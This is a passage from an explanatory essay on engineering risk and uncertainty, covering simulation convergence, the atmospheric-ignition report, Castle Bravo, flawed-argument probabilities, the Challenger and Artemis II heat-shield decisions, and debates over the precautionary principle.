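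Phillips and Roy compared the index with several alternatives, including Xing and Stern's, on flow problems that mostly had exact solutions. They looked at values at individual points, such as the pressure at one place on a surface. On coarse grids these local values converge much more slowly than totals such as drag, and Richardson's estimates for them were inaccurate. This matters for a bracket because steel begins to crack where the stress is highest, and that stress is a local value. Showing that the bracket's total deflection converges therefore doesn't establish that the stress beside the hole does.

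Using a bigger factor does not solve the problem. Phillips and Roy remark that a factor of 1,000 might make every band wide enough, but that the bands would be useless to the engineer.

Sometimes the formula gives no answer. If the three stresses were 112, 104 and 106, the result would have fallen and then risen, and no value of p would fit. *Summary of Uncertainty Procedure* (2018), a short set of instructions for flow calculations, mentions a fallback of three times the largest difference between any two results. Here that is 24, a sign that the grids are too coarse. Shock waves and other sudden jumps also violate the assumptions behind the formula. In a part with a perfectly sharp inside corner, the standard equations for elastic materials give an infinite stress at the corner, so each finer grid gives a higher value and the results never converge.

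### When the equations are wrong

Finer grids bring the result closer to the exact solution of the equations the engineer chose, but they can also make it agree less well with reality. Suppose a gauge on the real bracket reads 112. The coarsest grid also gave 112, so an engineer who stopped there would think the model was excellent. The finer grids show that the equations predict about 101, so the model is about 11 too low, and the discretisation error on the coarsest grid happened to cancel that error.

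At Tacoma Narrows, a more precise solution of the steady-wind equations would still have missed the twisting, which a wind-tunnel test could have revealed. But people who need to know beforehand whether an experiment is safe can't find out by running it.

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had this problem when they considered whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. In August 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against this possibility in a Los Alamos report.

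The three physicists compared the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy by radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, that each reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions, and that the energy would stay in the air where it was released.

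Even so, the losses exceeded the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely at any temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains a safety factor, which fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 above 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across to start a reaction at such temperatures. By their figures, this would take the energy from completely fissioning roughly a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about a kilogram.

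A margin of 1.6 would be alarming if it came from a best estimate. It is more reassuring when nearly every doubtful number in the calculation was chosen pessimistically, because correcting those numbers should only increase the margin. This approach works when the answer is still safe with an unknown quantity set to its worst value.

It does not help with a process that nobody has included. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a remote possibility that the air would burn in some less simple way. They called for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

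In 1979, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published a more general analysis, which concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. They calculated that a reaction in the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain. These figures give a better idea of how remote the danger is than the ratio of 1.6 does.

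### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial reference site, gives the prediction as 6 megatons with a range of 4 to 8, so the actual yield was nearly twice the top of that range. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

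The usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, as inert. Lithium-6 was known to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but fast neutrons can make lithium-7 produce it too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites Castle Bravo as a dramatic case of a model that was too narrow.

That explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), two Los Alamos scientists, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. When Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 did not add much to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick can see why people believed the explanation, because the designers did have a poor understanding of one of the reactions in which lithium-7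 produces tritium. In March 1954 a published measurement of that reaction gave a value of 50 millibarns (a unit for how likely a reaction is). By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 325, close to the modern value.

Bates and Chadwick do not set out these calculations in their article, so outsiders cannot check them, but agreement between two laboratories is still better evidence than an explanation that merely fits the facts. They can only speculate that the real cause may have been that the 1954 calculations misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, and they think the full reason may never be known. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, the details of the miscalculation remain classified.

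The comparison with the 1946 report still holds after this correction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that a reaction would die out, so they could make every doubtful assumption in the same direction. Bravo's designers were trying to predict a yield, so they needed a central estimate with a range around it, and that range allowed only for the errors they had thought of. A deliberately high estimate would have been more useful for the safety of people downwind than an accurate-looking one.

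Bravo also shows how hard it can be to learn from a failed prediction. The model's treatment of lithium-7 was incomplete, and this gap had the sort of effect that could seem to explain the failure. Correcting only that gap would have left the main error in place.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues, who were researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, propose adding the possibility of such errors to the calculated risk. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

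P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The steel rod has a calculated failure probability of 2 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and that the rod would then have a 10 percent chance of failing. The sound case contributes 0.0002 × 0.99, or about 0.0002, and the flawed case contributes 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The total is about 1.2 in 1,000, six times the calculated figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of error.

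The chance that a calculation is wrong matters more as the probability it gives gets smaller. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the total risk is about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), on how courts should judge risky experiments, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When the calculated probability is that small, the only part of the risk worth discussing is the chance of a mistake.

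To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look separately at the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin got the age of the Earth wrong when he worked it out from the planet's heat, because his theory left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error in calculation, when one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. If the theory has a 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, the model 99.5 percent and the calculation 99.6 percent, the whole argument has a 99 percent chance of being sound.

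They apply this to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator that some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, and if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. The machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected limit on the risk was lower than the original.

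The obvious objection is that the added numbers are guesses, and in the rod example they account for five sixths of the total. If the rod's chance of failing after a bad calculation is 1 percent instead of 10, the total drops to 3 in 10,000. If the chance of a bad calculation is 5 percent instead of 1, the total rises to about 5 in 1,000. Someone who wants to approve or block a design could choose numbers that give the result they want.

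Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to know these values accurately, but some evidence exists on how often careful people make mistakes. One study they cite estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. In hospitals, about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong. Neither figure applies directly to structural engineering, where many mistakes are harmless or make a part stronger than it needs to be. To estimate the chance of failure after a bad calculation, an engineer could look at how similar parts performed when their designs turned out to contain errors.

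Anyone who leaves out the second term and uses the calculated figure alone is also guessing, because they assume either that the argument cannot be flawed or that a flaw would not make failure more likely. Both assumptions are harder to defend than a rough estimate of the term. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, adds that people often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because they cannot avoid choosing and doing nothing is one of the options.

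If a calculated probability is moderate, doubt about the calculation could just as well lower the estimated risk as raise it. But if the figure is one in a billion, doubt should usually raise the estimate, because nearly any other value would be higher.

Taken too far, the argument might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it helps less with a new technology when people can describe a plausible way for it to cause harm but cannot say how likely that is.

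For an ordinary structure, the formula is most useful for deciding what to check next. Halving the rod's calculated failure probability would lower the total from about 1.2 to 1.1 in 1,000, if the guesses stay the same. Having a second engineer repeat the analysis by a different method might cut the chance of an undetected mistake from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, lowering the total to about 0.3 in 1,000. The second engineer has to work independently, because someone who starts from the same drawings and assumptions may well repeat the same mistake.

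## When damage appears and nothing fails: Challenger and Artemis II

When a machine returns from a flight with damage nobody predicted, its engineers can treat the flight as evidence that the machine is strong or that their analysis is wrong. NASA has twice faced this choice with a crew waiting for the next flight. In January 1986 it launched the space shuttle Challenger even though hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, and all seven people on board died. In April 2026 it sent four astronauts around the Moon in a capsule with the same type of heat shield that had lost pieces on its only previous return from the Moon, and they came back unharmed.

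### "A safety factor of three"

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and the designers did not expect hot gas to erode the rings. When engineers took used boosters apart, they found that gas had eroded some rings and sometimes blown past one. The damage varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody could explain why.

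On one flight in January 1985, the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. In experiments, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials said the seals had "a safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, called this a strange use of the term. He wrote that if engineers design a bridge to carry a load without cracking, and that load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

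The officials had compared the ring's strength with the damage seen on an earlier flight, not with anything the designers had planned for. Without knowing what caused the erosion, they had no reason to think it would stay below that level.

Engineers had a formula for erosion, fitted to data from a similar material. Erosion rose as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring, so doubling the heat increased erosion by about half. But some measurements were twice what the formula predicted. If the formula predicted erosion of a third of the radius, this scatter alone could raise it to two thirds. If the gas also delivered twice the expected heat, the erosion would reach the full radius, eliminating the safety factor of three. Feynman noted that nobody could predict the strength of the gas jet, because it depended on holes that formed in the joint's putty.

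### The odds of losing a shuttle

According to Feynman, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

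The launch range's safety officer had used the record of earlier solid rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that those earlier rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

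NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 39 percent. Two losses in 135 flights rule out the managers' figure but are compatible with any risk from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19 per flight.

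Around the end of the shuttle programme in 2011, NASA analysts used what they had learned since the early flights to estimate how risky those flights had been. They put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 per flight, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. By that estimate, even the engineers of 1986 were about ten times too optimistic. But at 1 in 10, the shuttle would have had only an 8 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did, so either the early crews were lucky or the later estimate is somewhat too high.

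### The night before the launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA against launching in the cold forecast for the next morning. The company recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous launch. NASA managers questioned this advice during a conference call, and Thiokol asked for five minutes to discuss it privately.

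Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the discussion took about half an hour. When the company's managers came back on the line, they said that the temperature evidence was inconclusive, so they recommended a launch. A company representative later explained that the engineers could not prove it was unsafe to fly below 53°F.

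A contractor would normally have to show that its hardware was ready to fly, so inconclusive evidence would be a reason to wait. That night the engineers had to show that it was not ready. No shuttle had flown with seals as cold as they would be at this launch, so neither side could prove much about what would happen. The launch went ahead because the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers.

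The evidence was also stronger than it seemed on the call. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found that all four launches below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but anyone on the call could have made the same comparison.

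The senior officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against it in writing or that its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, after hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster.

### How damage became normal

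The sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision* on the tenth anniversary of the accident. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* draws on her book to examine the conference call. Vaughan argued that people mostly followed the safety rules, rejecting the common view that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. In her account, when engineers found erosion, they reported it, analysed it and judged it an acceptable risk. They then treated similar damage as normal, and accepting somewhat worse damage on a later flight required only a small extension of the earlier judgement.

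Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Bridge designers did something similar when they lengthened their spans a little at a time until they were building far beyond their experience. Schedule pressure made it harder to stop and reconsider, and warnings lost detail as they passed up through the organisation, so senior managers thought they were seeing a known problem that others had already dealt with.

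Feynman described a similar drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines, which did not cause the accident. At first, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades. American aviation regulators would have counted a crack as a failure, but NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, when engineers had found the earliest cracks. The last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, so the original rule would have given a limit of 550 seconds. Supporters of the new limit argued that only a broken blade was a failure and that cracks were a maintenance matter. Feynman conceded that they might be right, since three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades and none had broken, but he doubted that anyone knew cracks would always grow slowly enough.

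Vaughan's account is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Engineers often have good reasons to accept unexpected damage after studying it, but to outsiders this can look much like drift. Feynman thought that surviving earlier flights did not guarantee surviving the next one unless engineers completely understood the damage, but they rarely understand anything completely. NASA's critics and defenders disagreed about how much understanding was enough for Artemis II.

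### Missing pieces of a heat shield

Orion, the capsule for NASA's Artemis missions, returns from the Moon at about 25,000 miles an hour. Its heat shield is 16.5 feet across and has an outer layer of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away evenly as it heats up. On Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight in late 2022, lumps of the charred layer broke off instead. In *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), NASA's Office of Inspector General reported more than 100 such places, along with unexpected melting in the bolts between the capsule and its service module. It recommended that NASA make sure it had a good understanding of the cause before launching a crew.

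The cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA said a crew would have been safe. Officials had reasoned about the shuttle's seals in much the same way, but this time NASA delayed the next mission to look for the cause.

NASA announced the cause of the damage in December 2024. Avcoat gives off gas as it heats, and the gas normally escapes through the porous char on the surface. Artemis I had made a "skip" entry, dipping into the atmosphere, rising again and then making its final descent. Between the dips the surface received less heat, so char formed more slowly, while the hot material underneath kept producing gas. The gas could not get out, and its pressure cracked the Avcoat.

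Before Artemis I, engineers simulated the skip on the ground at higher heating rates than the capsule later experienced in flight. The extra heat formed porous char, which let the gas escape, so the samples performed well. The harsher test therefore hid the weakness, much as overloading the Comet's test cabin had slowed its fatigue cracks.

After the flight, engineers ran 121 tests at several facilities. At NASA's Ames Research Center in California, they reproduced the heating on Artemis I using an arc jet, which heats gas with an electric arc and blows it at a sample, and the Avcoat cracked. They also took about 200 samples from the returned shield. A few areas had been porous from the start, and none of these had cracked. This is good evidence for the gas explanation because the porous and non-porous areas went through the same flight. An independent team reviewed the work for three months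 and agreed on the cause.

### Flying the existing shield

The Artemis II capsule already had its heat shield, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reports that replacing it would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more. But by NASA's explanation, this shield was worse than the one that had cracked on Artemis I. About 6 percent of the Artemis I shield's surface was porous, while the new shield had no porous areas, according to Wattles in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*. NASA had made that change before it knew that porosity mattered. It did so to make the bond between the shield and the capsule easier to check, according to Krishna (2026) in *Artemis II's last test*.

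NASA therefore shortened the distance Orion could travel between entering the atmosphere and splashing down, so that the capsule would rise less after its first dip and the heat shield's surface would stay hot enough to let gas through. The change would give the crew less room to steer away from bad weather and expose the shield to higher sustained heating.

In case the new path did not work, NASA engineers also analysed the loss of an entire block of Avcoat. They concluded that the carbon-fibre structure underneath would hold and the crew would survive. Samples of that structure had briefly withstood re-entry temperatures in tests. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, told Wattles that nobody had put the structure there as a backup and that its presence was lucky. He had no strong fears for the crew, but he called the risk moderate rather than low.

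### Camarda's case against the flight

Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher and former astronaut, thought NASA was repeating the mistakes that led to the loss of Challenger. *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026) objects mainly to a program called the Crack Indication Tool, which engineers had calibrated on flat samples four to six inches wide. The tool could estimate when a crack might start but could not predict how it would grow or when a large piece would break off. Camarda compared it to the model of O-ring erosion, which left out how the booster joint opened under pressure.

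NASA had also run Monte Carlo simulations, repeating the calculations many times with varied inputs. Camarda replied that varying the inputs does not help if the equations leave out the process that causes the failure. He pointed out that Avcoat's permeability can vary a thousandfold or more within one block, and that a crack changes the permeability, which changes the pressure that drives the crack.

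Camarda also used NASA's own data to challenge its explanation. A chart in an internal report showed that about 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first dip, before the skip could have trapped any gas. He concluded that changing the entry path "would do little to prevent spallation", the breaking away of pieces.

According to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, he wanted NASA to try the new path without a crew first. An uncrewed flight would have revealed almost everything about the shield that Artemis II did, without risking four lives. It would also have used up a rocket and delayed a programme that was already years behind schedule. Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer outside NASA, thought the mission would probably succeed but put the risk of the shield failing between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50, without giving a calculation.

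Other sceptics changed their minds. In *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026), Paul Hill, who led the independent review, said he had expected to tell the engineers their plan would never work, but found that they had a better case than he thought. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the review team, accepted that NASA did not fully understand the physics. He was persuaded mainly by the analysis of a lost block and by how well the program matched laboratory tests and the cracking on Artemis I.

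### Nine places instead of 103

The day before splashdown, Krishna reported that Howard Hu, who managed the Orion programme, expected some char loss, but much less than on Artemis I. The capsule landed in the Pacific on April 10, 2026, and after the first inspections NASA (2026) reported much less char loss than on Artemis I, in both number and size.

In October, NASA (2026) reported nine places with char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said that the shield had performed in line with preflight predictions. Tests on material from the shield were still under way at Marshall. The Vanguard USA's *NASA* (2026) adds that NASA has changed the Artemis III shield to make its Avcoat more uniform and more permeable.

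The crew's survival is weak evidence of who was right, because both sides had expected it. Camarda told Wattles that a safe return was likely, and that he feared NASA would take it as proof that its decisions were sound. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, one success shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of failure is below 95 percent.

Suppose an observer thought before the flight that the probability of a fatal failure was equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of a safe return would be 98 percent in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second. After the landing, the observer should raise the chance that the lower risk was correct only from 50 percent to 50.5 percent.

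The damage is much better evidence, because the two sides had made different predictions about it. Suppose the same observer thought NASA's explanation and Camarda's doubts were equally likely to be right, and gave a large drop in char loss a 90 percent chance if NASA was right and a 10 percent chance if it was wrong. After seeing a large drop, the observer should be 90 percent confident in NASA's explanation. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a correct prediction is stronger evidence when the rival view made that result unlikely.

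By Camarda's figures, about 40 percent of the damage on Artemis I had nothing to do with the skip. If so, a change that fixed only the skip should have left around 40 damaged places. Engineers found nine on Artemis II, whose shield should have cracked more easily than the first. The comparison is rough, because his percentage covered only the medium and large pieces, and the new path may also have changed the heating during the first dip. Still, he seems to have underestimated how much the entry path mattered.

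The result is weaker evidence that NASA understands why. A hotter, shorter entry might reduce cracking for reasons that the gas explanation leaves out. Hu had also predicted only that the damage would be smaller, which is easier to get right than a specific amount. The shield did not lose a whole block, so the flight did not test the claim that the crew would survive such a loss.

### Judging the decision

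In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people rate a medical decision as better thought out if the patient recovers than if the patient dies, even when the doctor knew the same things in both cases. This tendency, called outcome bias, makes both launches hard to judge fairly. If the morning of January 28, 1986 had been warm, Challenger might well have come back with slightly eroded seals, and managers would have counted the flight as further evidence for the factor of three, even though their reasoning would have been just as poor.

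A fairer comparison uses what people knew before each launch, although the accuracy of a prediction shows up only afterwards.

| | Challenger | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
| Cause reproduced in a test | No, engineers could not explain why the erosion varied | Yes, samples cracked in the arc jet under the heating of Artemis I |
| Prediction made in advance | A fitted formula, with errors of up to a factor of two | Much less char loss, which the flight confirmed |
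| Consequences bounded | A cut ring held in a test, but nobody had bounded the erosion | Analysis showed the crew surviving the loss of a block |
| Dissent answered | Managers overruled the engineers, and senior officials did not hear of it | Reviewers accepted the explanation, but Camarda did not |

NASA had a much better case for flying in 2026 than in 1986, though the difference is smaller on some points than the table suggests. Camarda found in the independent review's report that a sample had cracked and shed material in an arc-jet test in 2019, three years before Artemis I. He says that when he raised this with NASA officials, one replied that hindsight is 20/20. If his account is right, NASA had tolerated an early warning sign in this shield too, and investigated thoroughly only after the damage appeared in flight. An essay in The Space Review called the shield a case of normalised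 deviance.

The analysis of a lost block was probably NASA's best answer to Camarda. He was right that nobody could predict how cracks would grow, and Olivas agreed. But if the crew would survive the loss of a whole block, engineers did not need to predict the growth of every crack. The 1946 argument that a bomb would not ignite the air was similar, but it covered every reaction rate up to the maximum, while NASA's covered one kind of damage. Camarda was not convinced that NASA's analysis had included every load on a full-sized shield.

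NASA listened to critics more in 2026 than it had in 1986, but the critics disagree about how well it listened. Olivas told Krishna that he could go anywhere, see anything and have independent tests done for him. Camarda says he had one day to read the documents before a meeting at NASA headquarters on January 8, 2026, which the agency's administrator opened by saying the decision was final. Stahl writes that both men appeared to accept the decision afterwards, but Camarda's statement contradicts this. Camarda also says NASA blacked out most of the independent review's report before releasing it, so outside engineers could not check the analysis.

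## Waiting until safety is shown, or acting under the conditions of an experiment

On the night before Challenger's last launch, the engineers had to show that flying was unsafe, and they couldn't. Supporters of the precautionary principle would have put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly. They hold that when harm may be grave and irreversible, whoever creates the risk must first show that the activity is safe.

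Much of the case for this view comes from what happened when governments waited for proof of harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators often disregarded such dangers because the link to disease was unproven, and proof came too late to prevent severe damage. A British factory inspector reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last form of asbestos until 1999.

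### From Rio to Wingspread

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that differ in how much they demand. In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed on a weak form, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much.

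The *Wingspread Statement*, drawn up in 1998 by scientists, officials, lawyers and environmental activists at a conference centre in Wisconsin, went further. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. It also calls for an open and democratic process that includes potentially affected people and examines every alternative, "including no action".

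The burden of proof means little until somebody specifies what the proponent must prove. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) reports Richard Stewart's four versions of the principle. Suppose a factory wants to discharge a new solvent into a river, and nobody is sure whether it harms fish.

- Under the mildest version, the regulator may limit the discharge without proof of harm.
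- Under the margin-of-safety version, the regulator sets the limit below the level at which tests have found harm.
- Under the best-technology version, the factory must install the best available filter unless it can show that the solvent poses no appreciable risk.
- Under the prohibitory version, the factory may not discharge any solvent unless it can show this.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006. He started from maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Anyone who followed maximin everywhere would hardly leave the house, so Gardiner restricted it to cases that meet four conditions:

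- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept
- the outcomes they fear are realistic

Spray cans in the 1970s are a good example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody could say how likely serious damage was, but the mechanism rested on known chemistry. Pump sprays and other propellants worked nearly as well, so people had little to gain from keeping CFCs. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. Refrigerators were a harder case, because several of the refrigerants that CFCs had replaced were poisonous or flammable.

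The conditions leave a lot to judgement, since people disagree about which gains they could do without. A cheaper deodorant matters little to most people, but a cheaper crop may matter a great deal to a poor farmer. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule matches people's intuitions about the main environmental cases. It argues that several different precautionary practices, like those used in navigation, match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

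### Repeated small risks of ruin

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former trader, and his colleagues instead limit the principle by the kind of harm. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) reserves the principle for ruin, meaning a loss from which a whole system can never recover, such as human extinction. For harm that stays local, the paper accepts ordinary risk management, in which people weigh costs against benefits.

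Their argument is that small risks of ruin add up. The formula for a device's chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of surviving n independent exposures. If each exposure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending everything, the results are:

| Exposures | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |

Gains on the other exposures do not make up for this, even if they are large on average. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on each round of a game, with a 99 percent chance of gaining 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing it all. On average, each round multiplies the gambler's money by 0.99 × 1.1, or about 1.09. After 100 rounds the average fortune is about 5,000 times the original stake, but the gambler has a 63 percent chance of having nothing. After 500 rounds the average is far larger, and the chance of ruin is above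 99 percent. The whole average comes from the few gamblers who never lose, and someone who can play only one series of rounds, as humanity can, will almost certainly not be one of them.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This conclusion follows only if the exposures continue and the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the first exposure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk never reaches 2 in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues would answer that someone who accepts one "one-off" risk has no reason to refuse the next. That is a good reason to keep a running total of the risks, but some risks could still be small enough to take.

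Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts for ever, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Taken literally, this would make a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ as bad as 1 in 10. But they also say that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not worrying. The calculation of survival doesn't need the assumption that ruin is infinitely bad, and the argument is better without it.

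They think ordinary risk management is enough for nuclear power on a small scale, because people have studied its dangers closely and an accident has local effects. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. They also warn that planting a single crop over large areas can make it fail everywhere at once, as the potato did in nineteenth-century Ireland. But even a famine on that scale would not come close to ending humanity, and they don't describe how a modified crop could do so. Their conclusions depend almost entirely on whether a risk counts as ruin, which the mathematics of repeated exposure cannot settle.

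### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

Sunstein accepts the weak form, which he considers close to a truism. He objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. His objection is that this rule gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing.

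Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a nuclear power plant. The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids the plant because it might release radiation. It also forbids banning the plant, because the country would then burn more coal, whose smoke also kills people. The Wingspread participants did ask for an examination of "no action", but they put the burden of proof only on those proposing an activity.

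Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle tells them what to do because they see only some of the risks. They give more weight to losses from a new technology than to the benefits they would forgo without it, they think of vivid dangers more easily, and many believe that nature is benign. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease. Sunstein concludes that countries are cautious about some risks and not others, and that a general commitment to precaution hides this.

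Taleb and colleagues reply that nature has gone billions of years without total ruin, and that people can trust this record without thinking nature benign. They add that their rule doesn't forbid crossing the road, because a person who dies doing so does not cause everyone else to die. This distinction defends their version of the rule against many of Sunstein's examples, but it doesn't help if refusing a technology also carries a risk of ruin.

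The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a more general reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He builds each version of the principle from three parts: how bad the harm must be, how much people must know about it, and what precaution they should then take. The precaution must be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. Consistency requires that the same version of the principle not also recommend against the precaution, and efficiency requires choosing cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

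The rule "ban anything that might harm health" fails the test of consistency because it forbids a nuclear plant and also forbids banning the plant, since the ban might harm health too. The government could instead count only harms on the scale of a major meltdown, require a scientifically plausible way for them to happen, and order a containment building around the reactor. This version passes because the building doesn't threaten harm on that scale. If two designs protect people equally well, efficiency means choosing the cheaper one.

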